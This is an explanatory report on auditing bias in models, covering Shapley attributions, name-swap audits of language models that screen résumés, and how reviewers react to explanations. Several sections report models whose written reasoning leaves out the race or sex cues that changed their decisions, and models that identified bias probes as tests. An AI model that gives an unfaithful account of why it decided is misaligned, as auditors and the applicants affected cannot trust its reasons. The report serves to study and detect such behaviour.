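Consider three models. The first ignores age. In the second, risk rises by a point a year until 50 and then falls by a point a year. In the third, it falls by a point a year until 50 and then rises at the same rate. Each model predicts the same risk at 40 as at 60, so the attribution for age is 0 in all three. But compared with the 40-year-old applicant, a 41-year-old gets the same risk in the first model, a point more in the second and a point less in the third. The attribution doesn't show the auditor how risk changes near the applicant's age because it depends on the curve far from that age.

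Bilodeau and colleagues show that for models flexible enough to behave this way, including most neural networks, no test based only on such an attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing. This applies to tests of whether a prediction reacts to small changes in a feature and of whether it rises or falls.

The guarantee has to hold for every possible model, including ones that ordinary training might never produce. The theorem is therefore compatible with the hate-speech results, where some attributions worked fairly well on real models. An auditor still has to test whether they work on the next model. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, so the problem isn't confined to artificial cases. It doesn't arise for linear models. For extremely small changes in a feature, Shapley values and integrated gradients remain unreliable, but the plain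 gradient gives the right answer.

They advise stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. For the three age curves, running the model at ages 39, 40 and 41 is enough. Popoola and Sheppard conclude more broadly that explanations added after training can never certify that a model reasons the same way about every group, because this requires assumptions about causes that the data can't supply.

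### How much a clean result should count

Since attributions sometimes find bias and sometimes miss it, an auditor has to decide how much a clean result should change her mind. That depends on how often biased and unbiased models each get one:

odds of bias afterwards = odds of bias before × (share of biased models that pass / share of unbiased models that pass)

Suppose she starts with even odds, and the test catches 80% of biased models but wrongly flags 20% of the others. This means 20% of biased models pass and 80% of unbiased ones do. If her model passes, the odds of bias fall from 1 to 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, a 20% chance. If the test catches only 55% and wrongly flags 45%, the odds fall to 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, a 45% chance.

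| Test (illustrative rates) | Chance of bias before | After a clean result | After a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 20% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Catches 55%, wrongly flags 45% | 50% | 45% | 55% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

These rates are invented. The hate-speech study reports correlations for individual predictions, not the share of biased models that a method would catch. The census study included no fair models, so it couldn't measure how often a method wrongly flags one. An auditor could estimate both rates for her own kind of model by building some versions with a known bias and some without, as Liu and Yang did with the stroke models.

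The chance that a model is biased after a test also depends on how common biased models are. If only one in five is biased, a clean result on the better test lowers the chance from 20% to about 6%, while a flag raises it to just 50%, which is enough to justify further investigation but not to establish bias.

Some clean results provide no evidence. For example, if a model leaves out race and the Shapley value treats features as independent, the attribution to race is always zero. This is true whether or not the model relies on race through proxies, so the result doesn't change the odds that it does.

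The calculation also assumes that nobody has interfered with the test. Deck and colleagues report that whoever controls a model can manipulate its explanations so that they show no bias. An explanation that shows no bias therefore deserves less weight when it comes from a developer with something to gain than when an auditor has produced it independently.

Running more explanation methods helps only if they fail on different models. If the 55% test could be repeated with independent errors, seven clean results in a row would lower the chance of bias from 50% to about 20%, the same as one clean result from the 80% test. But real methods often share their errors. Shapley values and integrated gradients would both give 0 for age in all three age models, so an auditor who had run one would learn nothing new from the other.

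## Language models that screen résumés: stated reasons against name-swap tests

A language model that screens job applicants reads a résumé and a job posting and often returns a yes or no with a paragraph of reasons, whereas a hate-speech classifier returns a probability that an analyst can attribute to individual words. The model's input has no column for race or sex that an employer could delete or give zero weight, but the model can infer both from first names, pronouns, colleges, clubs and languages.

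An analyst computes a Shapley value from a model's predictions, but a language model's stated reasons are more text that it generates, and nothing guarantees that they match what drove the decision. As with attributions, checking whether the stated reasons disclose the influence of race or sex requires an independent measure of that influence.

In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims from job applicants (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). The plaintiffs allege that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

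### The same résumé under two names

Economists have long tested employers by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In one experiment at 108 large US companies, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applications with distinctively White names than for those with distinctively Black names. Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on language models.

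They took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs and invented four candidates for each, with an education, an employment history and an age. They made two copies of every candidate, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. The model saw one copy at a time. Its instructions were to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. This gave 24,024 pairs per model. Pairs in which both copies get the same answer cancel out, so

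gap = (pairs where only the White name gets a yes − pairs where only the Black name does) / all pairs

GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, output "yes" for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. If race made no difference, each of the 1,396 split pairs would be equally likely to favour either name. We would then expect about 698 each way, with a standard deviation of about 19, and 953 is far outside that range.

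For GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, the counts were 871 and 904. The gap is 0.14 points in favour of Black names, which could easily be chance, but the two copies got different answers in 7% of pairs. For GPT-oss-120b, they differed in 12% of pairs, although that model approved only 13% of candidates. Of the candidates it approved under a White name, it rejected more than two in five under a Black name, and about as many changed in the other direction. Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with race, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run, and two White names might also get different answers. Repeating identical prompts and comparing pairs of White names would show how much of the 12% is noise.

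### The gaps in 14 models

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on race and 13 of them on sex, using 48,048 pairs per model in the sex test. The table shows half of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured White names over Black names, or male names over female names.

| Model | Released | Share approved (race test) | Race gap, points | Sex gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
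| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (may be chance) | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (may be chance) | +0.11 (may be chance) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of those nine results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. In the test for sex, ten of the 12 newer models favoured women.

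Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of one model, GPT-3.5-turbo. They also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women. That correlation depends on GPT-3.5-turbo too, and is about zero when recalculated from their figures for the other 12 models.

A different kind of audit supports their suspicion that later training produces these gaps. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 models candidates for 177 occupations, with race, sex and disability stated explicitly. Models trained to follow instructions and social norms picked women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. If a model selects about half of all candidates, 8% more often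 means a gap of about 4 percentage points, which is larger than any race gap in the name-swap audit.

The team also compared ten of these models with versions that had not had this training. The training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large. But it also made the effects of qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, because the earlier versions had barely responded to the résumé. Much of the growth in the demographic effects may therefore have occurred because the models became more responsive in general. This can't explain why disabled candidates fare worse. For that difference, the researchers point to the training data of one model family, Olmo-3, in which texts arguing for equal standing were 40% rarer for disability than for race.

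The direction of the gap can also depend on what an employer asks the model for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary. In every combination of model and assigned role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Part of this difference came from wording, because the researchers had also described the men with words like "technical" and the women with words like "understanding". When the descriptions were identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models assigned the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four assigned the role of a senior expert. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found the same split between hiring and pay in models that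 are now old: most were more likely to hire women but offered them lower pay. An audit of interview decisions alone would have suggested that only men were at a disadvantage.

### How the audit changes the result

In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), 14 models judged requests for charitable aid. They scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White ones when rating one request at a time, but placed some minority claimants lower when ranking requests side by side. When dividing $10,000 among claimants who openly differed only in race or sex, nearly all the models split the money equally.

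Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether ratings and rankings also point in opposite directions in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and changed only the names. They did not find the reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the ratings advantage for Black names was 0.047 points, about half the published figure, and the approval gap was 0.2 points, which could be chance.

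The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, about twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, though the difference could be due to chance.

When all four candidates on a list had the same résumé under different names, the models always ranked them as tied. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties were not a special response to race. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of bias. Because these lists can't show whether a model prefers one group, Vohra and Ravikiran based their results on lists that mixed stronger and weaker résumés and gave each group an equal share of both.

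The researchers were nearly misled when they reworded the instructions and Black candidates seemed to lose 0.32 rating points. In that smaller sample, the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01.

Their results don't show that the models are fair. They used only 12 basic résumés and could not rule out small effects. The test could reliably detect differences that the researchers had planted, but only if these were larger than the effects in dispute. Other prompts can also produce much larger gaps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate and at first found almost no gap. They then added Meta's name, location and description of its culture to the prompt. The gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 to 11 points in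 Mistral Small 24B, and reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It disappeared in those three when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, but came back when they also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. (For that last step they replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone, with an older Claude model.)

A published number such as the 1.04 points for Qwen3.5-397B therefore depends on the prompt, the résumés and the form of answer as well as the model. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the same model among five and found no clear gap across the group as a whole. An employer that adds a company description or asks for a ranking can't assume that either result applies, and needs to repeat the test with its own prompt.

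### Whether the reasons mention race or sex

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Karvonen and Marks searched this text for mentions of race and sex. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet approved Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or sex. Its reasoning mentioned neither attribute as a factor in any of these 63 cases, though with a sample this small, the true rate of disclosure could still be as high as about 5%. Karvonen and Marks also found no such mentions in the reasoning of three other models with significant gaps in approval rates.

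*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into an automatic search. One language model reads a few applications and suggests attributes that might matter. A program then creates two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and compares the tested model's decisions. When the decision changes, another language model checks whether the tested model's reasoning cites the attribute. If the effect is significant and the reasoning cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the changed cases, the program reports a hidden influence.

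The search covered seven models. In hiring, it found hidden effects of roughly 3 to 5 points, favouring women in five models and Black-sounding names in five. All the résumés were for a software engineering job, so the direction of the effects might differ for nurses or drivers.

One example comes from lending. Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications with identical finances that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved one and rejected the other. In the rejection, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and in the approval, as a concern that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed. Either explanation would look reasonable on its own. Over 2,500 applications, minority religions raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, and the model's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

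To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to prefer certain applicants and not to admit it. The search found 85% of these planted preferences. When they told the model to state its preferences openly, the search never reported them as hidden.

A model can mention race without saying that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but in lending it described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The search counts such a denial as a mention, so if a model denied using race but used it anyway, race might not appear among the hidden influences.

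It also matters whether an employer sees a model's private reasoning or only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested models with misleading hints, not names. When a model's private reasoning acknowledged a hint, the answer shown to the user left it out 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it.

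The absence of race from a model's stated reasons is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it. Like any clean audit result, this absence is informative only if it is less common in biased models than in unbiased ones, and in Karvonen and Marks's name-swap tests, models with large gaps never mentioned race.

Asking a model for reasons doesn't reliably reduce bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) removed names from résumés but left cultural markers such as languages and hobbies. Across 18 models that compared candidates directly, asking for a rationale narrowed the disparity between groups in nine models and widened it in the other nine. Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking for reasons made models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, without consistently reducing the gap between men and women.

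### Changing how the model represents race

Researchers with access to a model's internals can test the influence of race without relying on what it writes. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists over texts about White people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, scaled to length 1. How far a list v lies along that direction is its projection, v·u. They then replaced each v with

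v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. Since u has length 1, the projection of v′ is always b. If the averages were 2 for one group and 6 for the other, every piece of text would end up at 4, whichever name was on the résumé. They did the same for sex.

This edit reduced the gaps in four open models to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 points in every setting. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The directions came from short invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on real résumés.

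On résumés without names, some models favoured candidates affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. Editing the race direction also removed most of this gap, so race is a likelier cause than prestige or location. The college was acting as a proxy for race, which an employer who had only deleted names would have missed.

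Internal differences don't always affect decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary study of mortgage applications, found no gap in a name-swap test of open models. However, artificially strengthening the models' internal signal for race reversed many decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that an internal signal for expertise differed between demographic groups even though hiring rates did not. A model that represents race but decides the same way for every group does not rely on race in that test, but a different prompt or further training could connect the signal to the decision.

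### Narratives about another model's prediction

Some organisations use a conventional model to make the decision and a language model only to explain it. Researchers can then compare the written reasons with what is known about how the conventional model decides. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained random forests without protected attributes on data about credit, employment, school performance and law school. They calculated Shapley values for 100 people with unfavourable predictions in each dataset. Five language models then received each person's details and the three most important features, and wrote a short explanation for that person.

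The researchers wrote the prompts with the person's protected attributes, without them, and with one of them changed. When the prompt included the attributes, the narratives mentioned an average of 1.1% to 6.8% of them, depending on the model. Outside the school dataset, 45 of the 46 mentions were disclaimers that the attribute had not been used.

A disclaimer that race "played no role" only repeats what the developer told the language models in the prompt. It is also true only of the direct use of race, and a rejected applicant who reads it has no way of knowing that it doesn't cover proxies.

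In the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the disclaimers more often for non-white applicants (38%) than for white ones (12%). When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share with a disclaimer fell from 38% to 10%. The narratives had a limit of 250 words, and those with a disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other features. Non-white applicants' narratives mentioned 14.7% of these features when the prompt included race and 28.0% when it did not.

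In the school data, some language models' explanations also gave a student's health as a reason, although the random forest had not used it. GPT-4o-mini's explanations to students in poor health included the claim that their condition could significantly affect their performance.

Withholding protected attributes prevents most of these mentions but leaves another problem, which Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods. In the employment data, one to five years of experience improved the prediction for every employee who had it. GPT-4o-mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because more experience sounds better. Women were more likely than men to have one to five years of experience, so the narratives correctly stated the direction of the most important feature's effect for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. The two most accurate models, Claude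 Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant difference in accuracy between groups.

### Written reasons as leads

Written reasons do contain real information about a model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Other language models saw the first decision and had to predict the second, with and without the first model's explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

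gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, for the same decisions. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain something another model can't work out from the case alone.

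Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, so four men would die instead of four women. Its stated reason was that it avoided active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

Such cases were not typical, though. In income predictions, misleading explanations were no more common when sex or race changed than when they stayed the same.

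This is consistent with the findings on hiring. Changing a name alters only a small share of decisions, so reasons that leave out race can still predict nearly all the others. An explanation that helps forecast a model's behaviour can therefore be no help in detecting a gap of 3 points.

The factors that models mention in their stated reasons are worth testing. Grok's comment "Shanice (likely underrepresented minority based on name)" gave an auditor grounds to run a name swap. Models in the hiring tests also cited how close a candidate lived and whether the candidate had international experience. Both factors affected decisions, and either could be a proxy for ethnic background.

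An auditor can also test a stated reason by adding the information it cites as missing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with quiz questions, where the "candidates" were possible answers with short profiles. If a model's stated reason for rejecting an answer was that its profile lacked a date of death, for example, Rastogi added one and asked again. In one set of 387 items, adding the missing fact changed the model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not replicate with other models or with more answer options. About a third of the reasons that cited a specific missing fact were false, because the profile already contained it.

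The same check would work on a résumé. If a model rejects a candidate for lacking management experience, the auditor can add some to the résumé and run it again under both names. If the addition helps one name more often than the other over many résumés, the stated reason was at best part of the explanation.

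## Loan officers, fraud analysts and lay people: what readers conclude

All these checks depend on someone reading the result correctly. A reviewer can notice something in an accurate explanation that should not be there and think of a reason why it makes sense, as the pneumonia doctors did with asthma (apparently rightly). To find out what an explanation contributes, researchers have to compare people who see it with people who see only the prediction. The test in which six annotators looked for racial bias in hate-speech predictions did not make this comparison, but several larger experiments did.

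### What loan officers and data scientists look for

Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, ran workshops at an Italian bank with six loan officers and six data scientists, in separate groups. Each group received 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications with the decision on each, and discussed how to look for unfairness. A researcher drew whatever charts the participants asked for. The workshops had no comparison group, so the study shows how people reason but not how often they are right.

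The loan officers and data scientists both considered it unfair for an AI to use gender or citizenship, and both asked for approval rates by group. But the loan officers mostly thought about individual applicants and whether they could afford the loan. One asked why car and healthcare loans should get different decisions if the applicant could afford either. The data scientists preferred statistics about groups and wanted to combine features to find disadvantaged subgroups. One objected to comparing individuals, asking, "How do we assess that two people are similar?"

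A reviewer who compares pairs of applicants is unlikely to notice a gap of three percentage points in approval rates, and one who finds equal approval rates can miss that the lender treated two similar applicants differently.

The loan officers also drew on what they knew about customers. One thought the higher rejection rate for foreign applicants was "not so small". Another said that nationals usually earn more and concluded that there was "nothing unusual".

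That explanation may be correct, and the bank could check it. Suppose the bank approves 80% of high earners and 50% of low earners, whatever their nationality. If 70% of nationals and 40% of foreigners are high earners, it approves 71% of nationals and 62% of foreigners, and income accounts for the whole gap. If foreigners are approved less often than nationals with the same income, the officer has explained away a real difference in treatment. Even if income accounts for the gap, someone still has to decide whether using it is justified.

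Nakao and colleagues then built a tool that displays fairness measures and a diagram of how features influence one another, and tested it with eight loan officers and nine data scientists. One officer said that seeing age matter more than gender or citizenship was "like a confirmation" of past experience. The researchers did not score whether participants found actual unfairness, because they consider fairness too subjective, so the study does not show whether the belief the tool confirmed was true. Four of the eight officers had trouble with the term "sensitive features", which users often took to mean any feature that mattered to the decision.

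### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Fraud review is easier to score because past orders come with a record of whether they were fraudulent. Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on three professional analysts at an online retailer and reported that the explanations improved accuracy. But half of the orders in their sample were fraudulent, a far higher share than analysts normally see, and an error on a small order counted as much as an error on a large one.

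Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new orders. This time 15% were fraudulent, as in the analysts' real work, and they could pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague. The researchers measured the revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer:

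share of revenue lost = (0.8 × value of good orders blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all good orders)

The 4 stands for the order plus expected future purchases worth three times as much. Blocking a good order has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, because the retailer refunds the cardholder, loses the goods and risks penalties and further fraud.

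Judging the analysts by accuracy would lead to a very different conclusion. Suppose that 85 of 100 equally valuable orders are good. An analyst who approves every order is right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any part of the experiment. But this analyst loses 45 / 340, or 13%, of the revenue, which is more than the real analysts lost.

Each row of the table covers 500 orders.

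| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per order | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5% | 79 | 49% |
| Details and the model's score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% |
| The same, with Shapley values | 9.7% | 67 | 38% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter (a method for tree models) | 10.0% | 66 | 41% |
| The same, with LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 39% |
| The same, with randomly chosen features as the "explanation" | 9.0% | 56 | 39% |
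| The same, with irrelevant features as the "explanation" | 9.7% | 62 | 30% |

The model's score saved the analysts almost 30 seconds per order. None of the explanations reduced the losses, and both Shapley values and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down by about 15 seconds. The lower share of frauds caught may be due to chance, since each row contains only about 75 frauds.

The analysts nevertheless felt surer with real explanations, answering "I'm sure" more than 10 percentage points more often than with the score alone. When the "explanation" consisted of irrelevant details, such as the seconds in an order's timestamp, they were less confident and rated their information much lower, but their decisions were about as good as with real explanations.

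The fixed order of the conditions makes the comparison less certain. The analysts saw the score alone before seeing explanations, so some of their extra confidence may have come from practice. They also saw the random and irrelevant features last, and by then they may have learned to ignore that part of the screen.

### Eight kinds of Shapley value and 3,735 reviews

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a larger experiment that assigned explanations at random. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people. Only five were professional fraud analysts, though many of the others knew machine learning well. The reviewers marked each case as a risk or not, using cases from card payments, two credit datasets, income records and maternal health records.

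Every reviewer saw some cases with only the model's score. In the others, the screen also showed the four largest Shapley values, with short, automatically generated reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The researchers tested eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in the features that have not yet entered the calculation. The table shows five of them, comparing the odds for accuracy and confidence with those for cases without an explanation, and the odds for clarity with the average for all explained cases.

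| How the missing features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| With values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| With the average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With a separate random draw for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| With zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

None of the eight versions clearly changed accuracy, but the first three in the table clearly raised confidence. If reviewers felt strongly confident about 30% of cases without an explanation, multiplying those odds by 1.58 would raise the share to 40%.

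The accuracy results are less precise than the number of reviews suggests. For the version in the first row, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If reviewers were right in 80% of cases without an explanation, their accuracy with it could be from 73% to 85%. The experiment found no benefit, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

The version in the first row, which raised confidence most, is the correlated one from the personal-loan example. It can give weight to a feature that the model ignores. Reviewers found the version with separate random draws, which treats the features as independent, the clearest.

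The usual technical measures of explanation quality could not have predicted these reactions. Reviewers were even less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features, although developers often assume short explanations are easier to use.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Reviewers made far more mistakes when the model's score was badly off, but that comparison combines cases with and without explanations. To show that explanations made the problem worse, researchers would have to compare how often reviewers followed a wrong score when they saw an explanation and when they didn't. Higher confidence could still do harm if it led an analyst to skip a second look or a call to the customer.

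### Professionals who could see gender in the grade

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether experts object when an explanation reveals direct use of a protected attribute, which the fraud experiments did not test. Their study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, involved 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

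The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task and decided how much of a loan to pay back. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. One group chose without help, another had advice from an AI that left out gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that used both. The AI that used both strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

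The screen showed a grade for every characteristic, for example two plus signs for a man and two minus signs for a woman. The researchers had also warned the professionals that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate. The professionals still followed it just as often as the others followed the AI that left out gender and nationality.

Everyone who received advice also saw the grades, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. It does show that seeing that the AI used gender directly, together with an explicit warning, did not make these professionals follow the advice less. Some may have overlooked the grades, but interviews and workshops with a few of the professionals suggest another reason, which is that they put the company's interests ahead of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when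 to override the AI.

Taking gender and nationality out of the AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, because the professionals could still apply their own preferences. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants from their own country. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the experiment for the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

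### The same recommendations with different words highlighted

Lay people react when they see gender in an explanation, but their decisions don't necessarily improve. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

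The researchers had trained two models that gave identical recommendations for these 14 people. One used words about the occupation, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", while the other used words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". Participants saw the first model's important words highlighted, the second model's, or, in a comparison group, no highlighting. Six of the recommendations were wrong, and all followed the stereotype. The models labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

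| | No highlighting | Occupation words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness of the AI, from 1 to 5 | not asked | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gap between women and men in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | wider | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy are small and could be due to chance. Perceived fairness differed by one point, although both models made the same mistakes about the same people. Participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave it the highest. According to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered words than when they saw occupation words.

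A developer could exploit this by highlighting only harmless words. Schöffer, who led the biography experiment, reports in the dissertation *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (2023) that people also view a system more favourably when they get more information about it, other things being equal.

### Why overriding more often is not enough

The participants who saw gendered words overrode more wrong recommendations, but also more correct ones. The number of correct decisions is

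correct recommendations kept + wrong recommendations overridden

If eight recommendations are correct and six are wrong, a person who overrides three of each gets 5 + 3 = 8 decisions right. A more suspicious person who overrides four of each also gets 4 + 4 = 8 right. The extra overrides change who suffers from the mistakes but not how many mistakes there are.

This also explains how the gap between women and men could shrink without any gain in accuracy. Suppose readers mistake 41 of 100 women professors and 22 of 100 men professors for teachers. After seeing gendered words, they become more likely to label women as professors and men as teachers, so they mistake 36 women and 27 men. The gap falls from 19 points to 9, but the total stays at 63 mistakes. Some people may prefer this result because it spreads the mistakes more evenly. But readers got there by reacting to gender, not by recognising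 which recommendations were wrong. If the AI's mistakes had gone against the stereotype, the same reaction could have widened the gap.

Indiscriminate overriding does more harm when the model is more accurate. If 90 of 100 recommendations are correct and a reviewer overrides a fifth of them regardless of whether they are correct, 18 correct decisions become wrong and only 2 wrong ones become correct, so accuracy falls from 90% to 74%. To keep accuracy at 90%, the reviewer has to be nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. In the biography experiment, 1.3 times was enough to keep accuracy from falling, because nearly half of the recommendations were wrong. An experiment with so many errors makes distrust look less harmful than it would be at work.

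### A women's college instead of gender

Proxies are harder for readers to notice. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 lay people to predict whether borrowers would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others instead saw the applicant's college, which was sometimes a women's college. Within each group, some also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

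People who saw a chart that included gender rated the model as less fair than people who saw no chart. A chart that included the college made no clear difference to ratings. In both cases, people with a chart approved fewer women, so their decisions became less equal even when they had noticed the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a chart may help people rationalise an unfair prediction instead of challenging it.

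The charts also raised measured accuracy, partly because of the study's design. The researchers had added gender to real loan records in a way that made late repayment more common among women, so approving fewer women counted as more accurate.

Seeing gender in the explanation lowered perceived fairness in both experiments with lay people, but its effect on their decisions differed between the two. Someone reading a biography can judge the occupation from the text and may distrust the AI if "she" is highlighted. A loan applicant's profile offers fewer clues, so readers may take the bar for gender as information about risk.

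### Which practices have been tested

After participants had judged ten loans, Goyal and colleagues told them all that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that US guidelines use as a warning sign. They also told some of the participants who saw applicants' colleges how strongly each college was associated with women, and then everyone judged ten more loans. Among people who saw both colleges and explanations, these disclosures made the bias easier to recognise and led them to approve more women. Without explanations, learning about both the bias and the colleges changed how people viewed the model but not how equally they approved men and women.

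An explanation can therefore help a reader who already knows what to look for. But nobody judged the second set of loans without a disclosure, and everyone had just answered questions about fairness, so those questions may have caused part of the change. The practice also requires someone to measure the gap between groups first.

Amarasinghe and colleagues used fake explanations, with random and irrelevant features, as a control. A company can do the same with past cases whose outcomes it knows. If its reviewers decide equally well with fake and real explanations, it has no evidence that the content of the real ones is helping them.

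Writing down the expected directions before seeing the curves might help reviewers, because it gives them something definite to compare the curves with, as FICO's list of sixteen directions did for the network's curves. A loan officer who had written "no gap between nationals and foreigners with equal incomes" could have compared the gap with that expectation before calling it normal. But none of the experiments described here compared reviewers who wrote down their expectations with reviewers who did not. Gaudeul and colleagues asked all their participants to state their preferences first, so they had no comparison group either. A written list could also do harm if an expected direction is wrong and reviewers enforce it anyway.

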